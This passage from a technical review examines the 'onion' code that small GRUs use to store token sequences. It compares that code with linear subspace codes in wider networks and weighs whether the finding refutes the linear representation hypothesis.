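At 256 channels, only the pair swap works well. The single-token test is harder because it changes several tokens, but not by enough to explain the gap. If each single-token edit succeeded as often as a pair edit, and independently of the others, the single-token test would score about 0.9 at $N = 256$ and 0.2 at $N = 128$. The actual scores are 0.18 and 0.01. So at these sizes a token's record seems to depend on its neighbour. The linear probe's 0.89 at $N = 256$ is compatible with this, because a probe can read a token from a subspace that also reflects its neighbour, while swapping that subspace also brings in information about the wrong neighbour.

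The 128-channel networks are harder to classify. The pair swap works about half the time and the linear probe decodes under a third of the sequences, while the onion intervention scores 0.89. These results look like a weaker version of the small-network pattern, except that a GRU probe without feedback decodes 86% of sequences, compared with 25% at $N = 64$, so decoding no longer depends much on peeling. Perhaps these networks mix the two codes, with a few groups of channels that each hold a short onion. Gate plots would help test this, but the paper shows them only for $N = 64$ and $N = 1024$.

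The paper's introduction lists 128, 512 and 1,024 as the sizes at which networks use position-specific linear subspaces. Including 128 must be a mistake, since the single-token swap succeeds in 1% of cases at that size. A later passage gives the threshold as 512, which fits the scores.

### Gates that close one channel at a time

In the 1,024-channel network, unlike the 64-channel one, each gate stays open for the first few tokens and then closes sharply, at a position that varies by channel. The pattern is the same for every input sequence.

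Suppose a channel's gate in the idealised GRU is 1 for the first three tokens and 0 afterwards. Tokens 1 and 2 get a scale of 0 because the next token overwrites each of them. Token 3 gets a scale of 1 and later tokens never enter, so the channel holds only token 3. Channels whose gates close after the same token form a subspace for that position. If the nine positions share the channels equally, each subspace has about 114. These subspaces line up with the channels, so a researcher could find them without learning a rotation.

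### Why the onion intervention works on large networks

A channel that stores only token 3 has scales of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on. The onion intervention's formula, $g\gamma^j + \beta j + b$, can't produce an isolated peak like this. For positive $\gamma$, its curve bends in only one direction, but a peak with zeros on both sides has to bend in both directions. The intervention's score of 0.94 at $N = 1024$ is therefore surprising.

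Csordás and colleagues suggest that the gates close in a regular enough order for the formula to imitate them, with channels that decay at different rates acting as an ensemble. A small example shows how such an ensemble could work. Take three positions and three channels:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A, no decay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Channel B, halves each time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
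| Channel C, vanishes almost at once | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $-A + 4B - 3C$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The weighted sum of the channels peaks at position 2, even though no single channel does. The learned table $E$ can supply the weights because a symbol's entry can be large in one channel and negative in another, and the decoder sums the channels. Nine different positive decay rates are enough to build any pattern over nine positions this way. A network with more than a hundred channels per position has plenty of channels to combine, though nobody has checked whether the trained interventions do this.

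A successful onion edit is therefore weak evidence that a wide network uses an onion code. The edit succeeds in 98% of cases even on 1,024-channel GRUs without output feedback, which, according to Csordás and colleagues, cannot learn an onion code. Only a successful onion edit together with a failed linear swap distinguishes the small networks.

### Is there room for a linear code?

Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks use a different code because of their limited capacity. To store tokens linearly, a network needs a separate direction for each combination of symbol and position. They count 300 such directions, although 30 symbols and nine positions give 270. An onion code needs only 30 directions, one per symbol. A 64-channel state has room for 30 perpendicular directions but not for 270.

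A linear code doesn't need perpendicular directions. If the 30 symbols are spaced 12° apart around a circle, the correct symbol scores 1 and its nearest neighbours score $\cos 12° = 0.978$. Two dimensions per position would therefore be enough, or 18 for nine positions.

The margin of 0.022 is small, but adding a few dimensions increases it a lot. In five dimensions, there are 40 vectors with exactly two non-zero coordinates, each of them 1 or −1, such as (1, −1, 0, 0, 0). Each vector has a dot product of 2 with itself and at most 1 with any other, so the runner-up scores at most half as much as the correct symbol. Thirty of these vectors could represent the alphabet, and nine blocks of five dimensions would fill 45 of the 48 channels.

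So even the smallest network has room to store the tokens in separate subspaces with comfortable margins. But it also has to write each token into the right subspace and then present the subspaces to the output layer one at a time, with only three spare channels to keep track of this. An onion code makes the output step easier because the output layer can always read the largest component.

The number of channels at which single-token subspaces appear depends on output feedback, even though the results from the larger networks seem to fit the simple count of 270. In those networks, the subspaces appear somewhere between 256 and 512 channels.

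### Networks without output feedback

The 64-channel GRUs without output feedback served as a control for the linear search. At the other sizes, Csordás and colleagues found:

| Without output feedback | $N = 48$ | $N = 128$ | $N = 256$ | $N = 512$ | $N = 1024$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own accuracy, no edit | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear swap of single tokens | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
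| Linear swap of adjacent pairs | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion intervention | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Linear probe | 0.31 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without output feedback, clean single-token subspaces exist at 128 channels, although perpendicular directions would require 270. With feedback, the single-token swap fails at the same width, so a shortage of channels cannot explain the difference.

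The network seems to use the pair code at $N = 256$ because pairs help it look up the next token, which only works with output feedback. Capacity is also a poor explanation here, because a pair of symbols has 900 possible values, so storing pairs doesn't save space.

The control networks show that a 64-channel GRU can solve the task with a largely linear code, and slightly more accurately than with an onion code. Limited capacity may make small networks more likely to learn the onion code, but it doesn't require them to. Output feedback makes peeling easy, and networks with a small hidden state then seem to learn it during training.

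Csordás and colleagues changed only the hidden-state size. Another experiment would hold that size fixed and shrink the task. Five symbols and four positions make only 20 combinations, so a 64-channel state has room for a perpendicular direction for each. If limited capacity is the main cause of the onion code, such a network should use separate subspaces even with output feedback. If it still uses an onion code, feedback matters more than capacity.

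The 48-channel networks without feedback usually repeat the sequence correctly. Their average accuracy in Csordás and colleagues' complete results is 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.11 over five runs. Csordás and colleagues nevertheless treat them as an exception to the rule that the networks solve the task, and attribute this to the difficulty of telling so many directions apart in 48 dimensions. None of the three interventions explains how these networks store the sequence. The onion intervention is the most successful, but it works in only 24% of cases, even though the onion probe decodes 76% of sequences. The linear probe decodes 31%, so much of the information is in a form that a linear map can't read. The networks may use some other non-linear code, or a crowded linear code that a small error in the edit disrupts.

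### Sequence memories that rotate

Random vectors offer a baseline for how much a simple linear memory can hold. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, analysed recurrent networks that add each token's vector to a single state and turn the state between tokens. In their linear version, the update is

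$$h_t = \lambda U h_{t-1} + v(i_t)$$

where $v(i_t)$ is a random vector for the current symbol, $U$ is a fixed matrix that turns a vector without changing its length, and $\lambda$ makes old content grow or shrink. In the basic case $\lambda = 1$, so every token keeps its full size and the number of turns marks its position. To read the token from $K$ steps ago, the decoder undoes $K$ turns and picks the symbol whose vector fits best. The other tokens then look like random noise. For $M$ stored tokens the ratio of signal to noise is about $\sqrt{N/M}$, the same for every position.

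That ratio gives a rough prediction for nine tokens and 30 symbols (rough because the theory assumes long vectors and many tokens):

| | $N = 48$ | $N = 64$ | $N = 128$ | $N = 256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code, single token correct | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.998 |
| Random code, all nine correct | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Linear probe on GRUs with feedback | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.89 |

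The second row assumes that errors are independent. The last row covers sequences of different lengths, so the comparison is loose, but the GRUs become linearly readable over about the same range of widths in which a random linear code starts to work. Below that range, a network needs a better code than random vectors. Frady and colleagues estimate that a random linear code can hold at most about half a bit per channel. Storing nine tokens requires 0.69 bits per channel with 64 channels and 0.92 with 48. An onion code is one way to exceed the limit, but the 64-channel GRUs without feedback also exceed it, using a learned code that is mostly linear.

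Frady and colleagues mainly studied $\lambda$ of 1 or less, which favours recent tokens when it is below 1. They mention in a footnote that $\lambda$ above 1 would favour the oldest tokens over recent ones, and that the state would then need normalising to stop it from exploding. The onion code for forward repetition is this case without the turning. If $\lambda = 2.5$ and $U$ is the identity, each token is 0.4 times as large as the one before it, as in the toy model, and the GRU's averaging keeps the state within bounds. Without the turning, however, the decoder can't separate positions by undoing turns, so it has to peel.

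A delayed-recall task shows most clearly why other networks keep the turning. In *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) trained small recurrent networks to output, at every step, the input from $k$ steps earlier. They mostly analyzed networks with a two-dimensional state and a single number as input. In a linear network, an input that arrived $s$ steps ago contributes to the state along the direction $w_s = W_h^s W_x$, where $W_x$ writes the input into the state and $W_h$ is the recurrent matrix. A fixed readout should respond to $w_k$ and to no other $w_s$.

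The trained networks both shrink and rotate their inputs, so that the contributions spiral into the origin and the one due for output aligns most closely with the readout. Shrinking alone would not work, because older inputs would just be smaller copies of newer ones and the readout would always respond most strongly to the newest. Size can mark position only if the decoder removes the larger contributions first, which these networks do not do.

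Sharma and colleagues also found that non-linear networks can forget more abruptly. When they added a ReLU inside the recurrence, which sets negative values to zero, the network could push an old input into negative values and erase it at the next step. This resembles the contrast between the gradual and sharp gates, but here it comes from the non-linearity, not the width.

The networks also differed from the small GRUs when they had too few hidden dimensions to store every feature. They dropped the less important features entirely instead of storing them in layers. According to the summary in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), networks with five input features and two hidden dimensions kept five features at a delay of 0, three at a delay of 1, two at a delay of 2, and one from a delay of 3 onwards. The small GRUs have no unimportant tokens to drop,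 because losing any token makes the sequence wrong. Shi and colleagues add that only about 8% to 54% of the trained networks showed the geometries that Sharma and colleagues analysed, so training sometimes finds these good solutions but does not usually produce them.

The codes differ in two respects, how the size of a contribution changes and whether its direction turns:

| Network | Older tokens compared with newer ones | Direction of a token |
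|---|---|---|
| Basic model of Frady and colleagues | Same size | Turns |
| Linear networks of Sharma and colleagues | Smaller | Turns |
| Word-repeating LSTM of Momeni and colleagues | Larger | Turns |
| Small GRUs of Csordás and colleagues | Larger | Apparently fixed |

### Tests in other networks

The LSTM in this table appears to be the only other network in which anyone has tested the onion code directly. Lee and colleagues' September 2026 survey of counterexamples to linear representation cites only the 2024 study for the onion code. Momeni and colleagues took this LSTM from an existing model, whose designers had picked the smallest size that repeated all the training words perfectly. It is therefore narrow for its task, like the GRUs that use an onion code. Momeni and colleagues did not vary its width, so it is unknown whether a wider LSTM would switch to separate subspaces.

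Several other studies from 2026 trained recurrent networks on similar copying tasks without testing for an onion code. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 256 channels to copy or reverse six tokens from an alphabet of 20. They modelled the final state as a sum over positions, with each term combining a token vector with a position vector. When they replaced the real state with the modelled one, the decoder still produced the correct output 99.97% of the time.

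This is good evidence that the state is close to a sum of separate contributions, which the onion code also requires. But it doesn't distinguish an onion code from separate subspaces, because an onion code is the special case in which each position's vector is a single number. Linear probes were nearly perfect on the simple networks and less accurate at some positions in the GRUs and LSTMs. If limited capacity causes onion codes, one would be surprising there, since there are 256 channels for only 120 combinations of token and position.

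Reddy (2026), in *Auditing Finite-Lag Statistics of Recurrent Representations*, measured how far the hidden state moves at each step of reading in 64-channel networks that copied eight four-bit patterns after a short delay. In the trained GRUs, the average movement over all possible next inputs accounted for about 95% of the mean squared distance, up from 27% before training. The remaining 5% depended on which pattern arrived. Most of the change in state when a network reads a token may therefore not depend on the token, so the average movement should be subtracted before using that change to measure the token's scale.

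State-space models are the most interesting gap, since Csordás and colleagues chose the GRU partly with them in mind. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained linear state-space models with 128 channels to repeat an eight-symbol sequence several times. After the last input, the model runs with no further input and no output feedback. If $h$ is its state at that point, $A$ its recurrent matrix and $W_y$ its output matrix, the scores $u$ steps later are $W_y A^u h$. These scores are a linear function of $h$, so whenever the model outputs the right symbol, a linear probe on $h$ with weights $W_y A^u$ also predicts it correctly.

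A strict onion code is therefore impossible in Dräger's models, whatever their width. It becomes possible if a model receives its own outputs as inputs, because choosing the highest-scoring symbol is a non-linear step and the returned token can then cancel its own contribution. Most language models generate text with this kind of feedback, but nobody appears to have looked for an onion code in a state-space model that has it.

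## Judging whether the finding refutes linear representation

Csordás and colleagues present the onion code as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Whether it is one depends on what "feature" and "linear" mean, and researchers use several definitions of each.

### The counterexample argument

The token at each position is a feature of a GRU's computation because the GRU must use it to repeat the sequence. In the small GRUs, all the tokens share the same directions, so no direction isolates the third token, for example, from the others. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis requires every feature to be encoded linearly, and one feature without a linear encoding is enough to refute it.

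Onion interventions change the chosen token in 83 to 87% of cases, so the network clearly uses information of this kind. The claim that no direction isolates a token is less secure, because it rests on failed searches, a failed linear probe and a proof that covers only codes with one scale per position.

The argument doesn't depend on features being one-dimensional. Other researchers had already found features that need two dimensions, such as the days of the week, which some language models represent as points on a circle. Such a feature can still have its own two-dimensional subspace. In an onion code, the positions share all their dimensions, so allowing larger subspaces doesn't give each position its own.

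The paper's introduction gives a second version of the strong form, in which linear encodings are "entirely sufficient for a mechanistic analysis" of a network. This version is about what an explanation needs, so using it can lead to a different conclusion than using a definition based only on the geometry of the state.

### Adding and scaling

A month before the onion paper came out, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) included a note by Chris Olah, one of the authors of *Toy Models of Superposition*, on what "linear" should mean. Olah thought that the earlier definition had run together two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considered the second much more important and gave it two conditions:

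- **Composition as Addition:** the vector for several features together is the sum of their separate vectors.
- **Intensity as Scaling:** making a feature stronger or weaker lengthens or shortens its vector without changing what the vector means.

Olah wrote that if representations turned out not to be linear in this sense, it would be "back to the drawing board". Csordás and colleagues quote this passage to explain why a counterexample matters.

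An ideal onion code meets the addition condition because the state is a sum of token vectors. In the toy model, the state for *b a c d* is 1 × *b* + 0.4 × *a* + 0.16 × *c* + 0.064 × *d*. Olah notes that nearly perpendicular features guarantee this condition but aren't strictly necessary for it. The onion code meets it even though the vectors for *a* at two positions are parallel.

The scaling condition fails if the feature is "*a* at position 2". The vector for this feature is 0.4 × *a*. Multiplying it by 0.4 gives 0.16 × *a*, which is the vector for *a* at position 3. If we also multiply the contribution of *c* by 2.5, the state moves from (0.24, 0.936) to (−0.24, 0.936), and the model outputs *b c a d*. The scaling swapped *a* and *c*, when it should have changed only how strongly each was present.

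The intensity condition distinguishes the two codes even though a token is either at a position or not. If each position has its own subspace, doubling the second token's vector need not change which symbol the decoder picks at any position. In the toy model, the vector for the second token of *b a a d* can grow or shrink by at most 16% before the output changes. If it grows by 20%, the output becomes *b a a a*, so strengthening the second token changes the fourth.

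### A description that makes the code linear

The scaling problem disappears if we choose different features. Nobody appears to have published this reply to the onion paper, but it is probably the best defence of linearity, and it only requires grouping the sum by symbol instead of by position. For each symbol $w$, let

$$x_w = \sum_{j\,:\,i_j = w} \gamma^{\,j-1}$$

be the total of the scales at which $w$ occurs. The state is then

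$$h_L = \sum_w x_w\, v(w)$$

For *b a a d*, the values are $x_b = 1$, $x_a = 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56$ and $x_d = 0.064$. There are now 30 features, each with its own direction and an intensity that scales its vector, so both of Olah's conditions hold. With 48 or more channels, the 30 directions can be linearly independent, and a linear map can then recover every intensity. If $\gamma$ is below 1/2, no two sets of positions give the same intensity, so 0.56 can only come from positions 2 and 3.

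These features are less contrived than they look. The intensity $x_a$ is a kind of priority, because the earlier *a* first occurs, the larger it is. The output layer is linear and picks the highest-scoring symbol, so at each step it in effect compares the priorities of the 30 symbols.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defends linearity in a similar way against another supposed counterexample, the circle in which language models arrange the months of the year. Its experiments show that such circles can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs one-dimensional linear features. The circle therefore does not necessarily encode information non-linearly for the network to use in its calculation.

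In the onion code, however, the digits have a function, because the decoder has to peel them off one at a time. The priorities describe the state correctly, but an explanation of how the network repeats the sequence must also include the positions inside them. So this reply may save the hypothesis as a claim about geometry, but not as the claim that linear encodings are all a mechanistic analysis needs.

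Defining features too broadly also risks making the linear representation hypothesis empty. Every state is a weighted sum of its own channels, so if any number computed from the input can be a feature, the value of channel 17 is a feature whose direction is channel 17, and every network satisfies the hypothesis. Priorities are simpler and more meaningful than channel values, but their weights come from the network, not the task, so a network with a ratio of 0.3 would have slightly different features.

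The reply also depends on the onion code being strict, meaning that each token has exactly one direction. It is still uncertain whether the GRUs meet this condition, and the word-repeating LSTM of Momeni and colleagues does not, because a speech sound's direction there rotates with its position. But this rotation also weakens the original counterexample, because it lets a linear map use direction as well as size to tell positions apart.

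### Represented but not readable

Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation (a weighted sum of feature vectors) from linear accessibility (values that a linear probe can recover), and this distinction shows where the onion code stops being linear.

Each of the 270 yes-or-no features of the form "symbol $w$ is at position $j$" can be assigned the vector $\gamma^{\,j-1} v(w)$. The ideal onion state is the sum of the vectors for the features that are true, so linear representation holds without redefining the features.

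Linear accessibility fails because a probe that gives 1 for an *a* at position 2 gives 2.5 for an *a* at position 1, where it should give 0.

A weaker test would count any probe score above a threshold as a "yes". This works for position 1, because an *a* there contributes 1 and all later *a*s together contribute less than 0.67. It fails at every later position, for the reason given earlier with the sequences *x x*, *x y*, *y x* and *y y*. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an increasing activation function doesn't help, because any feature such a probe can detect is already separable by a threshold.

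They list the onion study among proposals for "alternate representation hypotheses". That fits their definition of the linear representation hypothesis, which includes both properties, since an ideal onion code has only one. Olah considered adding a condition much like accessibility, that features be "almost linearly readable", but was not confident that it belonged in the definition.

The code can pass a test based on sums of vectors and still fail Olah's scaling condition because its 270 features are all or nothing. If they could vary in strength, the vector 0.4 × *a* could mean that *a* is fully present at position 2 or that it is present at 40% strength at position 1, and no decoder could tell which. The onion code works because tokens are discrete. A feature that comes in degrees, such as the sentiment of a text, could not share its direction with another feature in this way unless the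 network rounded it to a few fixed levels.

Small departures from a strict onion code could matter more than expected, because Garg and colleagues prove that feature vectors can be almost parallel and still be linearly readable. But this requires long feature or probe vectors. If all of them have a length close to 1, the features must be nearly perpendicular for a linear probe to read them accurately. A GRU keeps its channels between −1 and 1, so a probe that separated nearly parallel contributions would need large weights, which would also magnify noise. Such a probe might exist for the small GRUs, but Csordás and colleagues did not find one.

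### Four kinds of linearity

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is really a family of claims about different mathematical objects. An ideal onion code satisfies some of them:

| Claim about the token at a given position | Does it hold in an ideal onion code? |
|---|---|
| Displacement: adding a fixed vector changes it | Yes, $\gamma^{\,j-1}(v(y) - v(x))$ always turns $x$ into $y$ at position $j$ |
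| Decoding: a linear probe can read it | Only at position 1 |
| Superposition: the state is a sum of feature vectors | Yes, but different positions share directions |
| Subspace: it has directions of its own | No |

The onion intervention adds the same vector for each combination of old token, new token and position, whatever the rest of the sequence contains. The best evidence for the onion code is therefore also evidence that the networks are linear in one respect.

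This matters for interpretability in general because researchers often change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal state and take success as evidence for linear representation. Yao and colleagues object to treating such vectors as interchangeable with probes, although both are lists of numbers. In the onion code, for example, adding 0.4 × (*c* − *a*) replaces an *a* with a *c* at position 2, but the output of a probe along *c* − *a* doesn't determine which symbol is there.

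They also ask which claims still hold after a change of coordinates. For a strict onion code, the claim that magnitude marks position does. Stretching the space along one axis changes the lengths of vectors in different directions by different amounts, but the onion code compares parallel vectors. If one contribution of *a* is 0.4 times another, it remains so under every invertible linear map. The result therefore isn't an artefact of the coordinates, and no other choice of coordinates would give each position its own subspace.

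### Naming the feature

Lee and colleagues propose a definition that requires a researcher to choose among these options. It specifies a measure of error and a tolerance, as well as the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. The feature is linearly represented if some linear map predicts it with an average error within the tolerance. Under a separate part of the definition, the network uses the representation if a specified intervention on it changes the output in the predicted way.

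For the 64-channel GRUs with output feedback, this gives nine separate claims about $h_L$, one for the token at each position. Csordás and colleagues report only how often the linear probe gets the whole sequence right. If the probe makes at least one mistake in 99% of sequences, its error rates at the nine positions must add up to at least 0.99, so at least one of them is 11% or higher. With a tolerance of 10%, at least one of the nine claims therefore fails, assuming that training found roughly the best linear map, but we can't tell which one from whole-sequence accuracy.

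The definition's criterion for use applies only to features that already meet its criterion for linear prediction. The definition therefore has no category for the onion result, in which a linear probe can't decode the tokens but an intervention shows that the network uses them.

In their table of examples, Lee and colleagues list the feature in the onion study as "token position". This fails their own requirement that a feature have a definite value for each input, because a sequence of nine tokens has nine positions. The study concerns which token is at each position.

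The label could instead mean the positions at which a given symbol occurs. The feature would then be close to the priority $x_w$, which an ideal onion code stores linearly, and the study would no longer be a counterexample.

A linear probe could even answer many yes-or-no questions about position. For example, $x_a$ is at least 0.4 if *a* occurs anywhere in the first two positions of a sequence, and less than 0.27 otherwise, even if every later token is an *a*. A threshold of 0.3 therefore separates the two cases, and other thresholds work for the first three positions, the first four and so on. The same probe fails to detect whether *a* is at position 2 exactly.

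This resembles the Othello case, where linear probes did much better once researchers relabelled black and white pieces as "mine" and "yours". That relabelling lost no information, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can recover the colours, but the questions about first occurrences do lose some. For *b a a d*, the answers show that *b* comes first, *a* second and *d* fourth, but only that the third token repeats *a* or *b*. The network outputs the right token, so it uses information that these features leave out.

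Training linear probes on both sets of questions would take little compute and would test whether the trained GRUs use an onion code. If they do, the probes should do well on "in the first $k$ positions" and badly on "at position $k$" for every $k$ after the first.

### How far the finding reaches

A counterexample in one network has limited consequences for work on others. Lee and colleagues point out that theoretical results assuming linear representation fail only where that assumption is false. Findings from linear methods remain valid as observations, but the justification for choosing those methods weakens if nobody has tested the assumption. This could affect many papers. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from two in 2022.

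Csordás and colleagues studied one synthetic task, which needs only ordered access, and don't know whether onion representations would help a model trained on more complex, real-world tasks. They tested only GRUs, but suspect that LSTMs and other gated networks would also benefit from onion representations, and think these could emerge in transformers and state-space models too.

The prediction about LSTMs has held up only in part, as the turning in the word-repeating network shows. Momeni and colleagues also looked for the pattern in the human brain, using recordings from 59 electrodes on the auditory cortex of nine people listening to short sentences. The change in activity from one speech sound to the next got smaller later in a word, even after they controlled for how predictable each sound was. This fits a code in which magnitude falls with position, but it is weak evidence for an onion,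 because they compared directions only for the broad classes of consonants and vowels and could not edit the activity to test whether the brain uses its magnitude.

The most serious limit is that the clearest onion codes occur in the smallest networks. Csordás and colleagues reply that large language models, though much bigger, may be under similar pressure because they have to represent an enormous number of features in a relatively small residual stream, the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer.

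The number of features may well be enormous. In another note in Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah describes a tool that extracted 13 million features from a language model. It found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Anthropic's model Claude can also describe individual coffee shops there. Olah estimated from this that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found.

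However, Olah also expected the missing features to be extremely rare, and linear codes work best for rare features. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of features a layer can store with linear access grows exponentially with its number of neurons, provided that only a few features are active at once. Linear access requires many neurons when many features are active at once. A large number of features is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect onion codes in large models. The reply would be stronger if it identified a place where a model has to keep many features active in one vector.

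Even then, someone would have to find the code in a large model, and an ordered list held in a single vector would be a good place to look. If the code is there, linear probes should recover the first item but fail on later ones, even after reasonable attempts to relabel the features. Subtracting the first item should make the second recoverable. The most telling test would be to add the same difference of two item vectors at a smaller scale, which should change a later item in the model's output. If each item had its own subspace, the scale would affect only the strength of the edit, not which item it changed.
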